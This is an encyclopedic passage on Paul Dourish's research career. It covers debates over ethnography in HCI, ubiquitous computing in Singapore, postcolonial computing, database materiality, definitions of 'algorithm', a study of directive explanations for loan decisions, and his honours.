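In "Ethnography Considered Harmful" (2009), Andy Crabtree, Tom Rodden, Peter Tolmie and Graham Button criticized this weakness. Rodden had worked with Dourish on shared categories for documents, and Button had worked with him on technomethodology. The four objected to a newer style of ethnography that had spread as computers moved out of the workplace. In their view, it replaced detailed studies of what people do with interpretations of their culture and criticism of design itself, and gave designers little they could use.

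Ethnomethodologists have a deeper reason to distrust cultural interpretation. If a researcher reports that families in some country have a different idea of privacy, she relies on the same everyday understanding of "family" and "privacy" as everyone else, so it is unclear why designers should trust her account over a journalist's or a tourist's. Ethnomethodologists would rather use a recorded case to show how one family decides who may open a bedroom door.

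The authors presented the paper at CHI in Boston, and a panel followed. According to an eyewitness account, GroupLens' *CHI Considered Useful*, three of the four panellists attacked the paper with a sarcasm the writer had never seen at a scientific conference. The first speaker from the audience told everyone on stage that they should be ashamed. The writer, who taught interface design, thought the panellists had performed better but leaned towards the authors because he wanted methods his students could use in industry.

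The two sides had more in common than the session suggested. In 2006 Dourish had borrowed Button's dismissive term "scenic fieldwork", meaning reports that amount to "I went there and this is what I saw". Both men wanted analysis but disagreed about what kind. The critics' method has a clear advantage for a team building a particular system, such as a display for air traffic controllers, because the team can check each claim against what the controllers did. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether families in several countries want a product at all. The comparison with tourists is also weaker than it seems. A tourist and an anthropologist may use the same everyday words, but an anthropologist who has spent two years in a town has had many more chances to find out that she was wrong.

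### Genevieve Bell and ubiquitous computing

In the 2006 paper, Dourish thanked Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist at Intel, among others. Intel had also helped to fund the work. Between 2001 and 2003, Bell had run InsideAsia, an ethnographic project that took her into homes in several countries. She and Dourish drew on it in another 2006 paper, *Back to the Shed*, which uses the garden shed to examine ideas about gender in visions of domestic technology. In *The Infrastructure of Experience and the Experience of Infrastructure* (2007), they considered how computing, once it leaves the desktop, changes people's experience of everyday space.

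Their main subject was ubiquitous computing, the PARC programme that Mark Weiser had started in the late 1980s. Dourish and Bell explain that Weiser saw it as a third age of computing. In the first, hundreds of people shared one mainframe, and in the second, each person had a desktop computer. In the third, tens or hundreds of small devices would serve each person. Weiser's 1991 article in *Scientific American* followed a fictional woman called Sal through a day among such devices, starting with an alarm clock that offered her coffee.

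In *Yesterday's tomorrows* (2006, in print 2007), Bell and Dourish asked why researchers were still describing much the same future. Almost a quarter of the papers at the field's main conference between 2001 and 2005 cited Weiser's founding articles. Of the 108 papers from 2001 to 2004, 47 per cent were oriented towards what Bell and Dourish called the "proximate future", which is always just around the corner. Yet the technology had changed enormously. Apple's new desktop computer in 1989 ran at 25 megahertz, a speed that would have been poor for a portable music player by 2006.

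Bell and Dourish argued that this habit did harm in three ways:

- Researchers who were always looking ahead overlooked the ubiquitous computing that people already had, because it did not resemble Sal's world.
- They could leave problems such as privacy for somebody else to clean up later.
- They imagined devices that worked together smoothly everywhere, although real networks and the lives of their users are much messier.

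Dourish and Bell used Singapore and South Korea as examples of ubiquitous computing that already existed. Singapore's government had launched a plan in 1992 to connect nearly every home, school and workplace. By the end of 2004, 92 per cent of the population owned a mobile phone. People hailed taxis by texting a code for their location. An electronic system charged drivers a varying fee, shown on large boards, to enter the business district, and taxi drivers asked their passengers whether to pay or go round. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the government helped set up online shrines so that Chinese families could honour their ancestors without crowding into cemeteries.

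Access to computing was uneven even in this small, rich country. More than a quarter of households had no computer, and about as many households used slow dial-up connections as used broadband. The government had announced in 1996 that it would filter political, religious and pornographic material. Across the two countries, Bell and Dourish found that computing was connected to matters Weiser's followers seldom discussed, including crowded housing, religious observance and several generations living together.

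A defender of Weiser could reply that Bell and Dourish can say his vision has come true only because they lower the standard. He wanted computers that people would hardly notice, but a phone constantly demands attention. Counting papers about the future is also weak evidence that researchers neglect the present, since people who build prototypes naturally write about things not yet in general use. And Singapore got its network by pursuing a vision of an "intelligent island" for more than a decade. Bell and Dourish point out that the Singaporean plan had milestones, so people could tell whether the government had met them. That is a good answer about Singapore, but it narrows their complaint, which becomes less about imagining a future than about never checking it against what has happened since.

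The Singapore case relies largely on statistics and short anecdotes, so it is better evidence that another kind of ubiquitous computing existed than of what living with it was like. Dourish and Bell developed the argument at greater length in *Divining a Digital Future*, which MIT Press published in 2011. They recall in the preface that they wrote the proposal in a hotel room in Geneva, between sessions of a conference on new media. In the subtitle, *Mess and Mythology in Ubiquitous Computing*, "mess" refers to the everyday practice that tidy scenarios leave out, and "mythology" to the stories that hold the field together, such as Weiser's three ages. The book also develops their argument that ethnography can give designers new concepts and questions as well as facts about users.

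In 2014 Dourish and Bell published "'Resistance is Futile'", in which they read science fiction alongside research on ubiquitous computing. They had already suggested in *Yesterday's tomorrows* that science fiction, like world's fairs and Disney's Tomorrowland, reveals how people understand the problems of their own time. Research scenarios can be read the same way. A story about a refrigerator that orders the milk assumes a household with a regular income, a delivery service and someone whose job has been to notice that the milk is low.

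### Postcolonial computing

Bell and Dourish described Weiser's vision as "a very American one". Design methods also come from particular places, and in "Postcolonial Computing" (2010), Dourish, Lilly Irani, Janet Vertesi, Kavita Philip and Rebecca Grinter examined their use in other places. The title draws on scholarship about how colonial rule continues to shape relations between countries after independence. At the time, many HCI researchers were designing technology for poorer countries, often with methods from Europe and North America. Dourish and his colleagues argued that these methods carry assumptions about who should speak, what counts as knowledge and who is entitled to design for whom.

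They also saw culture as something people continually make through what they do, not as a fixed set of national traits. A designer who believes Indians and Americans have fixed traits will adjust the product for each market without changing the design method. In their view, designers have a culture too, and a workshop in California is as much a product of its surroundings as one in Bangalore. Postcolonial computing is therefore a way of examining design anywhere, rather than a technique for poor countries.

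Irani's fieldwork in India shows how the assumptions behind a research method can fail in a new setting. She spent several weeks with a team designing water filters for village households in Andhra Pradesh. The researchers had planned to interview people one at a time, household by household. They found that relatives shared water and moved between several homes. One participant was sleeping at his aunt's while he built a house for his mother and sister. When the team began an individual collage exercise, neighbours gathered to join in, so the researchers made it a group activity. The original plan was based on the assumptions that households have clear boundaries and that people give their views best alone.

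A team at a design firm in Bangalore began a brainstorming session without sticky notes, using slips of paper and adhesive tack instead. The tack slowed them down, so a senior designer sent a junior one to the only shop on that side of the city that sold the notes. The group worked faster with them, but its ideas changed from drawings and little stories to short phrases. The method depended on an international supply chain and favoured ideas that fit on a small square of paper.

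The Bangalore designers sent for the notes themselves, so the methods were not simply imposed from abroad. Working in a style that designers elsewhere recognise helped to establish them as professionals. A firm competing for international clients might lose business if it replaced familiar methods with local ones. The water filter team had more freedom, because the villagers had no stake in the collage exercise and the researchers could change it on the spot. How far a design team can adapt its methods therefore depends partly on who pays for the work and what they expect, and knowing the local culture better does not remove that constraint.

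## Data, algorithms and AI, the Melbourne post and honours

Digital formats became one of Dourish's main subjects in the 2010s. Like the sticky notes in Bangalore, they suit some kinds of content better than others. He wrote about them with Melissa Mazmanian, a colleague at Irvine, in 2011, and alone in a 2014 essay on databases. His third book followed in 2017.

Dourish (2017), in *The Stuff of Bits*, argues that the form of a digital representation limits and shapes what people can do with it. He calls this the materiality of information. A photograph of a railway timetable and a spreadsheet of the same timetable contain the same times, but only the spreadsheet lets someone sort the trains by arrival. Dourish is more interested in these constraints than in the server farms and cables that people usually point to when they want to show that digital things have a physical existence.

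Manoff's (2020) review of *The Stuff of Bits* describes the book's four case studies. One is emulation, in which a new computer imitates an old one, so that people can play an old game on a laptop, for example. Dourish argues that the laptop gives the game a new material foundation, even though emulation seems to free it from its hardware. Another is the spreadsheet, whose grid suits a budget much better than it suits the reasons for spending the money. A third is internet routing. The machines that direct traffic keep tables showing where to send data for each block of addresses, so decisions about which organisations get blocks affect how large the tables grow. Dourish sees the internet as primarily "a network of institutions".

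### The same records in two databases

The remaining case study is about databases. A city housing office, for example, could record tenants' complaints in a relational database, which stores information in tables whose rows all have the same columns. Fowler and Sadalage (2012) wrote in *The future is: NoSQL Databases* that relational databases had dominated for two decades, and listed a mostly standard query language among their strengths.

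The office would have one table for landlords, one for flats and one for complaints. Each landlord's phone number appears once, so a clerk can correct it for everybody with one change. An official can also ask which landlords had more than five complaints about damp last winter, even if nobody foresaw the question when setting up the tables.

A complaint about a damp kitchen shared by three households doesn't fit the table, which has one column for "household", so the clerk has to pick one of them. Adding columns means changing a structure that other programs in the office rely on. Relational databases are also "notoriously hard to scale" (Stack Overflow, 2021), which makes it difficult to spread the data across regions, partly because a single query may need rows from several machines.

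NoSQL databases store data in various other ways. The New Republic cites MongoDB as an example, which holds "documents" that need not share a structure. In such a database, the office could keep each complaint as one document containing the tenant's account, the address, the photographs and the landlord's phone number. A document can list three households as easily as one. A program can fetch the whole complaint at once, and the office can put different documents on different machines.

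But the landlord's number may now appear in forty documents. When it changes, a program has to correct all forty. If the office keeps copies on several machines, some staff will see the old number for a while. The question about damp is also harder to answer, because one clerk wrote "damp" under "problem" and another wrote "wet wall" under "notes".

According to Manoff, Dourish identifies four properties that matter in the rise of NoSQL: granularity (the size of the units), associativity (how they are connected), multiplicity (the existence of several copies) and convergence (how the copies come to agree). Convergence was already the problem in his thesis, where Ann and Ben took away copies of a bibliography and Prospero had to merge them.

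The choice of database can also affect how the office is run. With tables, managers can easily count anything that has a column, and they may come to judge the service by those counts and overlook the shared kitchens, which have no column. Documents preserve that detail, but managers may not know how many damp flats the city has.

These effects are not absolute. The New Republic reports that advocates of relational databases often reply that their systems could do the same job, and that others then ask why anyone would want to. The housing office could add a column for free text, or its clerks could agree on standard headings for the documents. The format makes some tasks easier and others harder, but an office with enough money or determination can still do the harder ones.

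Manoff's objection is more serious. She expected the study of spreadsheets to explain how they shape thinking in organisations, but found that the book concentrates on technical processes and gives little space to their social effects. The technical account can't establish whether officials in the housing office overlook shared kitchens because the table has no column for them, or whether the column is missing because the city's rules recognise only one household per flat. Someone would have to spend time in the office to find out.

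### What counts as an algorithm

By the time the book appeared, journalists and social scientists were attributing many decisions about hiring, credit and news to "algorithms". In *Algorithms and their others* (2016), Dourish found this odd, because he remembered algorithms from his student days as ordinary technical objects. Computer scientists use the word for an abstract, formal description of a computational procedure. A sorting algorithm, for example, gives the steps for putting items in order, and the same steps apply to numbers, names or dates in any programming language.

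Dourish took his starting point from the title of a 1975 book by Niklaus Wirth, *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*. An algorithm is only one ingredient of a program, and it needs data in a suitable form. He then distinguished algorithms from four related things:

- **Automation** is the whole arrangement by which an organisation monitors people or makes decisions with computers, including the stored data and the legal or commercial authority behind it.
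- **Code** is the text of a program. Much of it does routine work such as reading files and checking for errors, and it may carry out the algorithm wrongly. The Heartbleed security flaw came from a mistake of this kind in trusted code.
- **Architecture** is the division of a large system into parts. The algorithm that prevents congestion on the internet works at both ends of a connection, usually in code by different people on different computers, so nobody can point to it in one place.
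- **Materialization** is a particular running system on particular hardware. Trying every possible password was once hopeless and is now trivial against simple passwords, although the procedure has not changed.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to a nurse who can afford it. The scoring formula may give too much weight to her postcode. Her records may list the same debt twice, or a programmer's mistake may turn a missing salary into zero. Or managers may have forbidden staff to overrule a score that was meant only as a rough guide. People who blame "the algorithm" could mean any of these, but inspecting the formula would reveal a fault only in the first case. In the other cases, the nurse would have no answer, even though a data supplier, a programmer or a manager was responsible.

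Dourish gives two reasons for using the word carefully. Ethnographers should take seriously the terms of the people they study, and critics who redefine a technical term are unlikely to persuade the engineers whose work they want to change. He wants critics to know when they are departing from the engineers' meaning, though he doesn't give that meaning any special authority.

He also questions whether inspecting algorithms would be enough to hold companies to account. He draws on Jenna Burrell, who had identified three reasons algorithms are hard to examine: companies keep them secret, few people have the training to read them, and machine-learning systems work with statistical patterns that may not match any human category. Inspection helps most with secrecy. When Occupy Wall Street activists suspected Twitter of keeping them off its list of trending topics, Twitter's engineers denied any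 censorship but could not say why the topic had not appeared. They knew how the ranking worked, but the result also depended on what millions of people had been posting from minute to minute, which nobody could recreate.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver, whom Dourish thanks in the paper, argued in *Algorithms as Culture* (2017) for a broader use of the word "algorithm". Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, notes Seaver's point that social scientists who write about algorithms often mean search engines or predictive policing, in which an algorithm is only one component. Seaver sees no need for them to change the word. As inkdroid explains, Seaver agrees with Dourish that "algorithm" means different things to different people, and adds the philosopher Annemarie Mol's idea that different practices produce different versions of an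 object. A computer scientist works with an abstract procedure, and a campaigner for accountability with a closed box that someone ought to open. An ethnographer can equally well study a sprawling system of people and software and call that the algorithm.

Seaver's version also lets researchers work without access to the code. He recommends "scavenging", or piecing together evidence from interviews, press releases, social media and conversations in conference hallways. Some of the engineers he interviewed gave the company's official account at first and spoke freely only after several meetings.

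Seaver has a strong reply to Dourish's point about respecting insiders' terms. He found that software developers often can't point to a definite thing called the algorithm either. If insiders use the word loosely, respecting their usage doesn't lead to the textbook definition. *Keyword* (2016), an encyclopedic entry on "algorithm", also denies that technical meanings must prevail over others.

The better usage depends on the purpose. The nurse needs to know which record, rule or line of code to challenge, so Dourish's distinctions help her more. Someone studying why a music service recommends certain songs, when several teams adjust it every week, will learn more from Seaver's approach. Dourish and Seaver's research programmes are more alike than their definitions, since Dourish also suggests studying how computer scientists use algorithms in their daily work, much as an earlier ethnographer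 studied mathematicians and their proofs.

### Work in Australia

Dourish had already worked on Australian material through his interest in postcolonial computing. In 2010 he published a paper on "computational thinking" in the Teaching From Country programme, in which Yolŋu people in northern Australia taught university students over the internet from their own lands. Computational thinking is the idea that everyone can benefit from approaching problems as computer scientists do. The paper's title pairs the term with "the postcolonial", which raises the question of whose way of thinking a method reflects.

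Other links with Australian universities followed. The *Talks* page of Dourish's website lists a lecture at RMIT University in Melbourne in 2013, on robotic exploration of deep space, and the Miegunyah lecture at the University of Melbourne in January 2016, on "The Social Lives of Algorithms". With a co-author at the University of New South Wales, Dourish later asked what ethnography could teach people who work with large data sets. The Queensland University of Technology's page *Professor Paul Dourish* names him as a partner investigator.

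Dourish's main Australian post is an honorary one in Computing and Information Systems at the University of Melbourne. He was an Honorary Senior Fellow there and is now, according to his own biography, an Honorary Professorial Fellow. His collaborators at the university have included Frank Vetere, a professor of human-computer interaction, and Liz Sonenberg, who works on AI for human decision-making. With them he worked on the practical problem of what to tell someone after a machine-learning system decides against them.

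### Explanations that tell people what to do

When Dourish wrote about algorithms in 2016, European legislators were already discussing a right to such explanations. He wondered how much explanation would be enough, and how anyone would explain a computer-generated explanation. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), Singh, Dourish and colleagues asked what kind of explanation people prefer.

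A common method is the counterfactual explanation, which describes how the facts would have to differ for the decision to change. Evan, one of the study's fictional customers, earns $30,000 and wants to borrow $12,500. The model rejects him, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would have approved the loan if he earned more than $42,000. Given Evan's data *x* and the model *f*, the software searches for altered data *c* that are as close as possible to *x* and make *f(c)* an approval.

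Evan now knows where he has to get to, but not how to get there. A directive explanation adds a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation on the way from *x* to *c*. Singh and colleagues propose generating it as follows:

1. Treat Evan's possible circumstances as a set of states, with his present situation as the start and an approved application as the goal.
2. List the actions open to him, such as asking for a promotion or taking a second job.
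3. Give each action a cost, and a probability of leading to each possible next state. A request for promotion may fail and leave him on $30,000.
4. Search for the policy that offers the best balance between reaching the goal and keeping the cost down.

This is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. The researchers built a trial version and used its output as a guide, but wrote the explanations used in the study by hand.

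They trained a model on real lending records and based 15 scenarios on its decisions, nine of which were refusals. Seventy people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers excluded 16 whose written answers suggested they had not engaged with the task. The remaining 54 played a loan officer and ranked three explanations for each customer, which gave 810 rankings.

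| Explanation | Example | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, specific | The target, plus "pay off your car loan" | 396 (49%) | 176 (22%) |
| Directive, generic | The target, plus "reduce your total debt" | 214 (26%) | 212 (26%) |
| Non-directive | The target only | 200 (25%) | 422 (52%) |

The 810 rankings are not independent, because each person supplied 15 of them, so the researchers also compared the totals for each participant. They got the same result. On average, a participant ranked the specific advice first in about seven of the 15 scenarios and each alternative first in about four.

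Preferences varied with the participant and the scenario. Evan's was one of four scenarios in which participants were most likely to choose the explanation without advice. The advice was to change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion, and many participants found it condescending or impolite. One wrote that getting a better job "is easier said than done". In the other three scenarios, the bank had approved the loan, so the customer had nothing to put right.

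The study supports only the conclusion that people who imagine giving bad news often like to include a concrete step. It has no data on what rejected applicants wanted to hear, or on what happened to anyone who tried to act on the advice. The $42,000 threshold also depends on everything else about Evan staying the same. If he takes a second job and the bank updates its model before he applies again, he may follow the advice and still not get the loan.

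The 2023 journal version describes two online studies, one quantitative and one qualitative, which covered employee satisfaction as well as credit. Participants again showed a significant preference for both kinds of directive explanation, and the paper concluded that choosing the right kind requires information about the recipient and the circumstances. This fits Dourish's earlier argument about context. A programmer can't decide in advance that "get a promotion" is useful advice, because it may help some applicants and insult others.

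The work also qualifies Dourish's 2016 claim that a credit card company that blocks a suspicious purchase cannot say exactly what was suspicious about it. The Melbourne researchers could find the income that would change Evan's result by trying different values in the model. However, they had a simple model and clearly labelled data. The income threshold also shows only what would reverse the decision, not whether the decision was fair.

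Dourish also co-authored a follow-up, *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2024), which presents a way to rate how useful such explanations are. The researchers call an explanation actionable "if people can use the information to identify actions" that would change the decision. They tested whether the tool could distinguish between types of explanation, using loan decisions and predictions of which employees would resign. Other researchers have applied the approach in medicine, including in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023).

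### The Steckler Center and current research

In February 2020 Dourish gave a talk on the materialities of artificial intelligence at the New School in New York. In January 2021 UC Irvine announced a $5 million gift from an alumnus to establish the Steckler Center for Responsible, Ethical, and Accessible Technology (CREATE), which Dourish directs. That July the university named him to the Steckler Endowed Chair. The Platform Economies Research Network's *Paul Dourish named Steckler Endowed Chair* said he would continue his research into "the practical contexts in which AI and data systems are deployed".

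On his home page, Dourish describes much of his current work as the study of "data imaginaries", the part data and technology play in how people imagine problems and futures. One of his examples is local government, the subject of a paper he co-wrote in 2024. He asks how city employees come to see a problem as one that data tools could solve, what they do when the tools don't quite fit, and what happens if someone still has to use them in twenty or thirty years.

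A planning department might, for instance, consider buying an AI system to sort building applications. Using Dourish's questions, its managers would ask whether the backlog comes from slow sorting or from a shortage of inspectors, which no sorting system would fix. They would also need to decide who will handle unusual applications and who will maintain the system after the supplier stops supporting it. The department would still need to test how accurately the system sorts, but accurate sorting would not make up for choosing the wrong problem.

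### Honours

Several of Dourish's honours come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, and from SIGCHI, its special interest group on human-computer interaction. The earliest honour listed below is for a paper on hospital work that he wrote with Madhu Reddy and others.

| Date | Honour | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Diana Forsythe Award, American Medical Informatics Association | "Asking Questions", a paper on the information needs of staff in a surgical intensive care unit |
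| 2008 | SIGCHI Academy | Contributions to human-computer interaction |
| 2015 | ACM Fellow | Contributions to social computing and human-computer interaction |
| 2016 | CSCW Lasting Impact Award | The 1992 paper on awareness, with Victoria Bellotti |
| 2021 | CSCW Lasting Impact Award | The 1996 paper on space and place, with Steve Harrison |
| January 2022 (announced) | Fellow, American Association for the Advancement of Science | Distinguished work in advancing science or its applications |
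| 2025 | SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award | Fundamental and influential research over a career |
| 7 April 2026 | International Fellow, Royal Society of Edinburgh | Excellence in a discipline and a commitment to advancing knowledge for the benefit of society |

Dourish is also a Fellow of the British Computer Society, an honour his biography lists without a date.

The Lasting Impact Award goes to papers at least ten years old. When Dourish received it in 2021, university teaching had recently moved to video, and many professors were frustrated that students kept their cameras off. Dourish suggested in Murray's *Paul Dourish Wins Lasting Impact Award for Rethinking Interaction Design* that the 1996 paper could help explain "why those mismatches arise". The professor may think of the class as a lecture hall, where everyone is normally visible, while the student is sitting in a bedroom.
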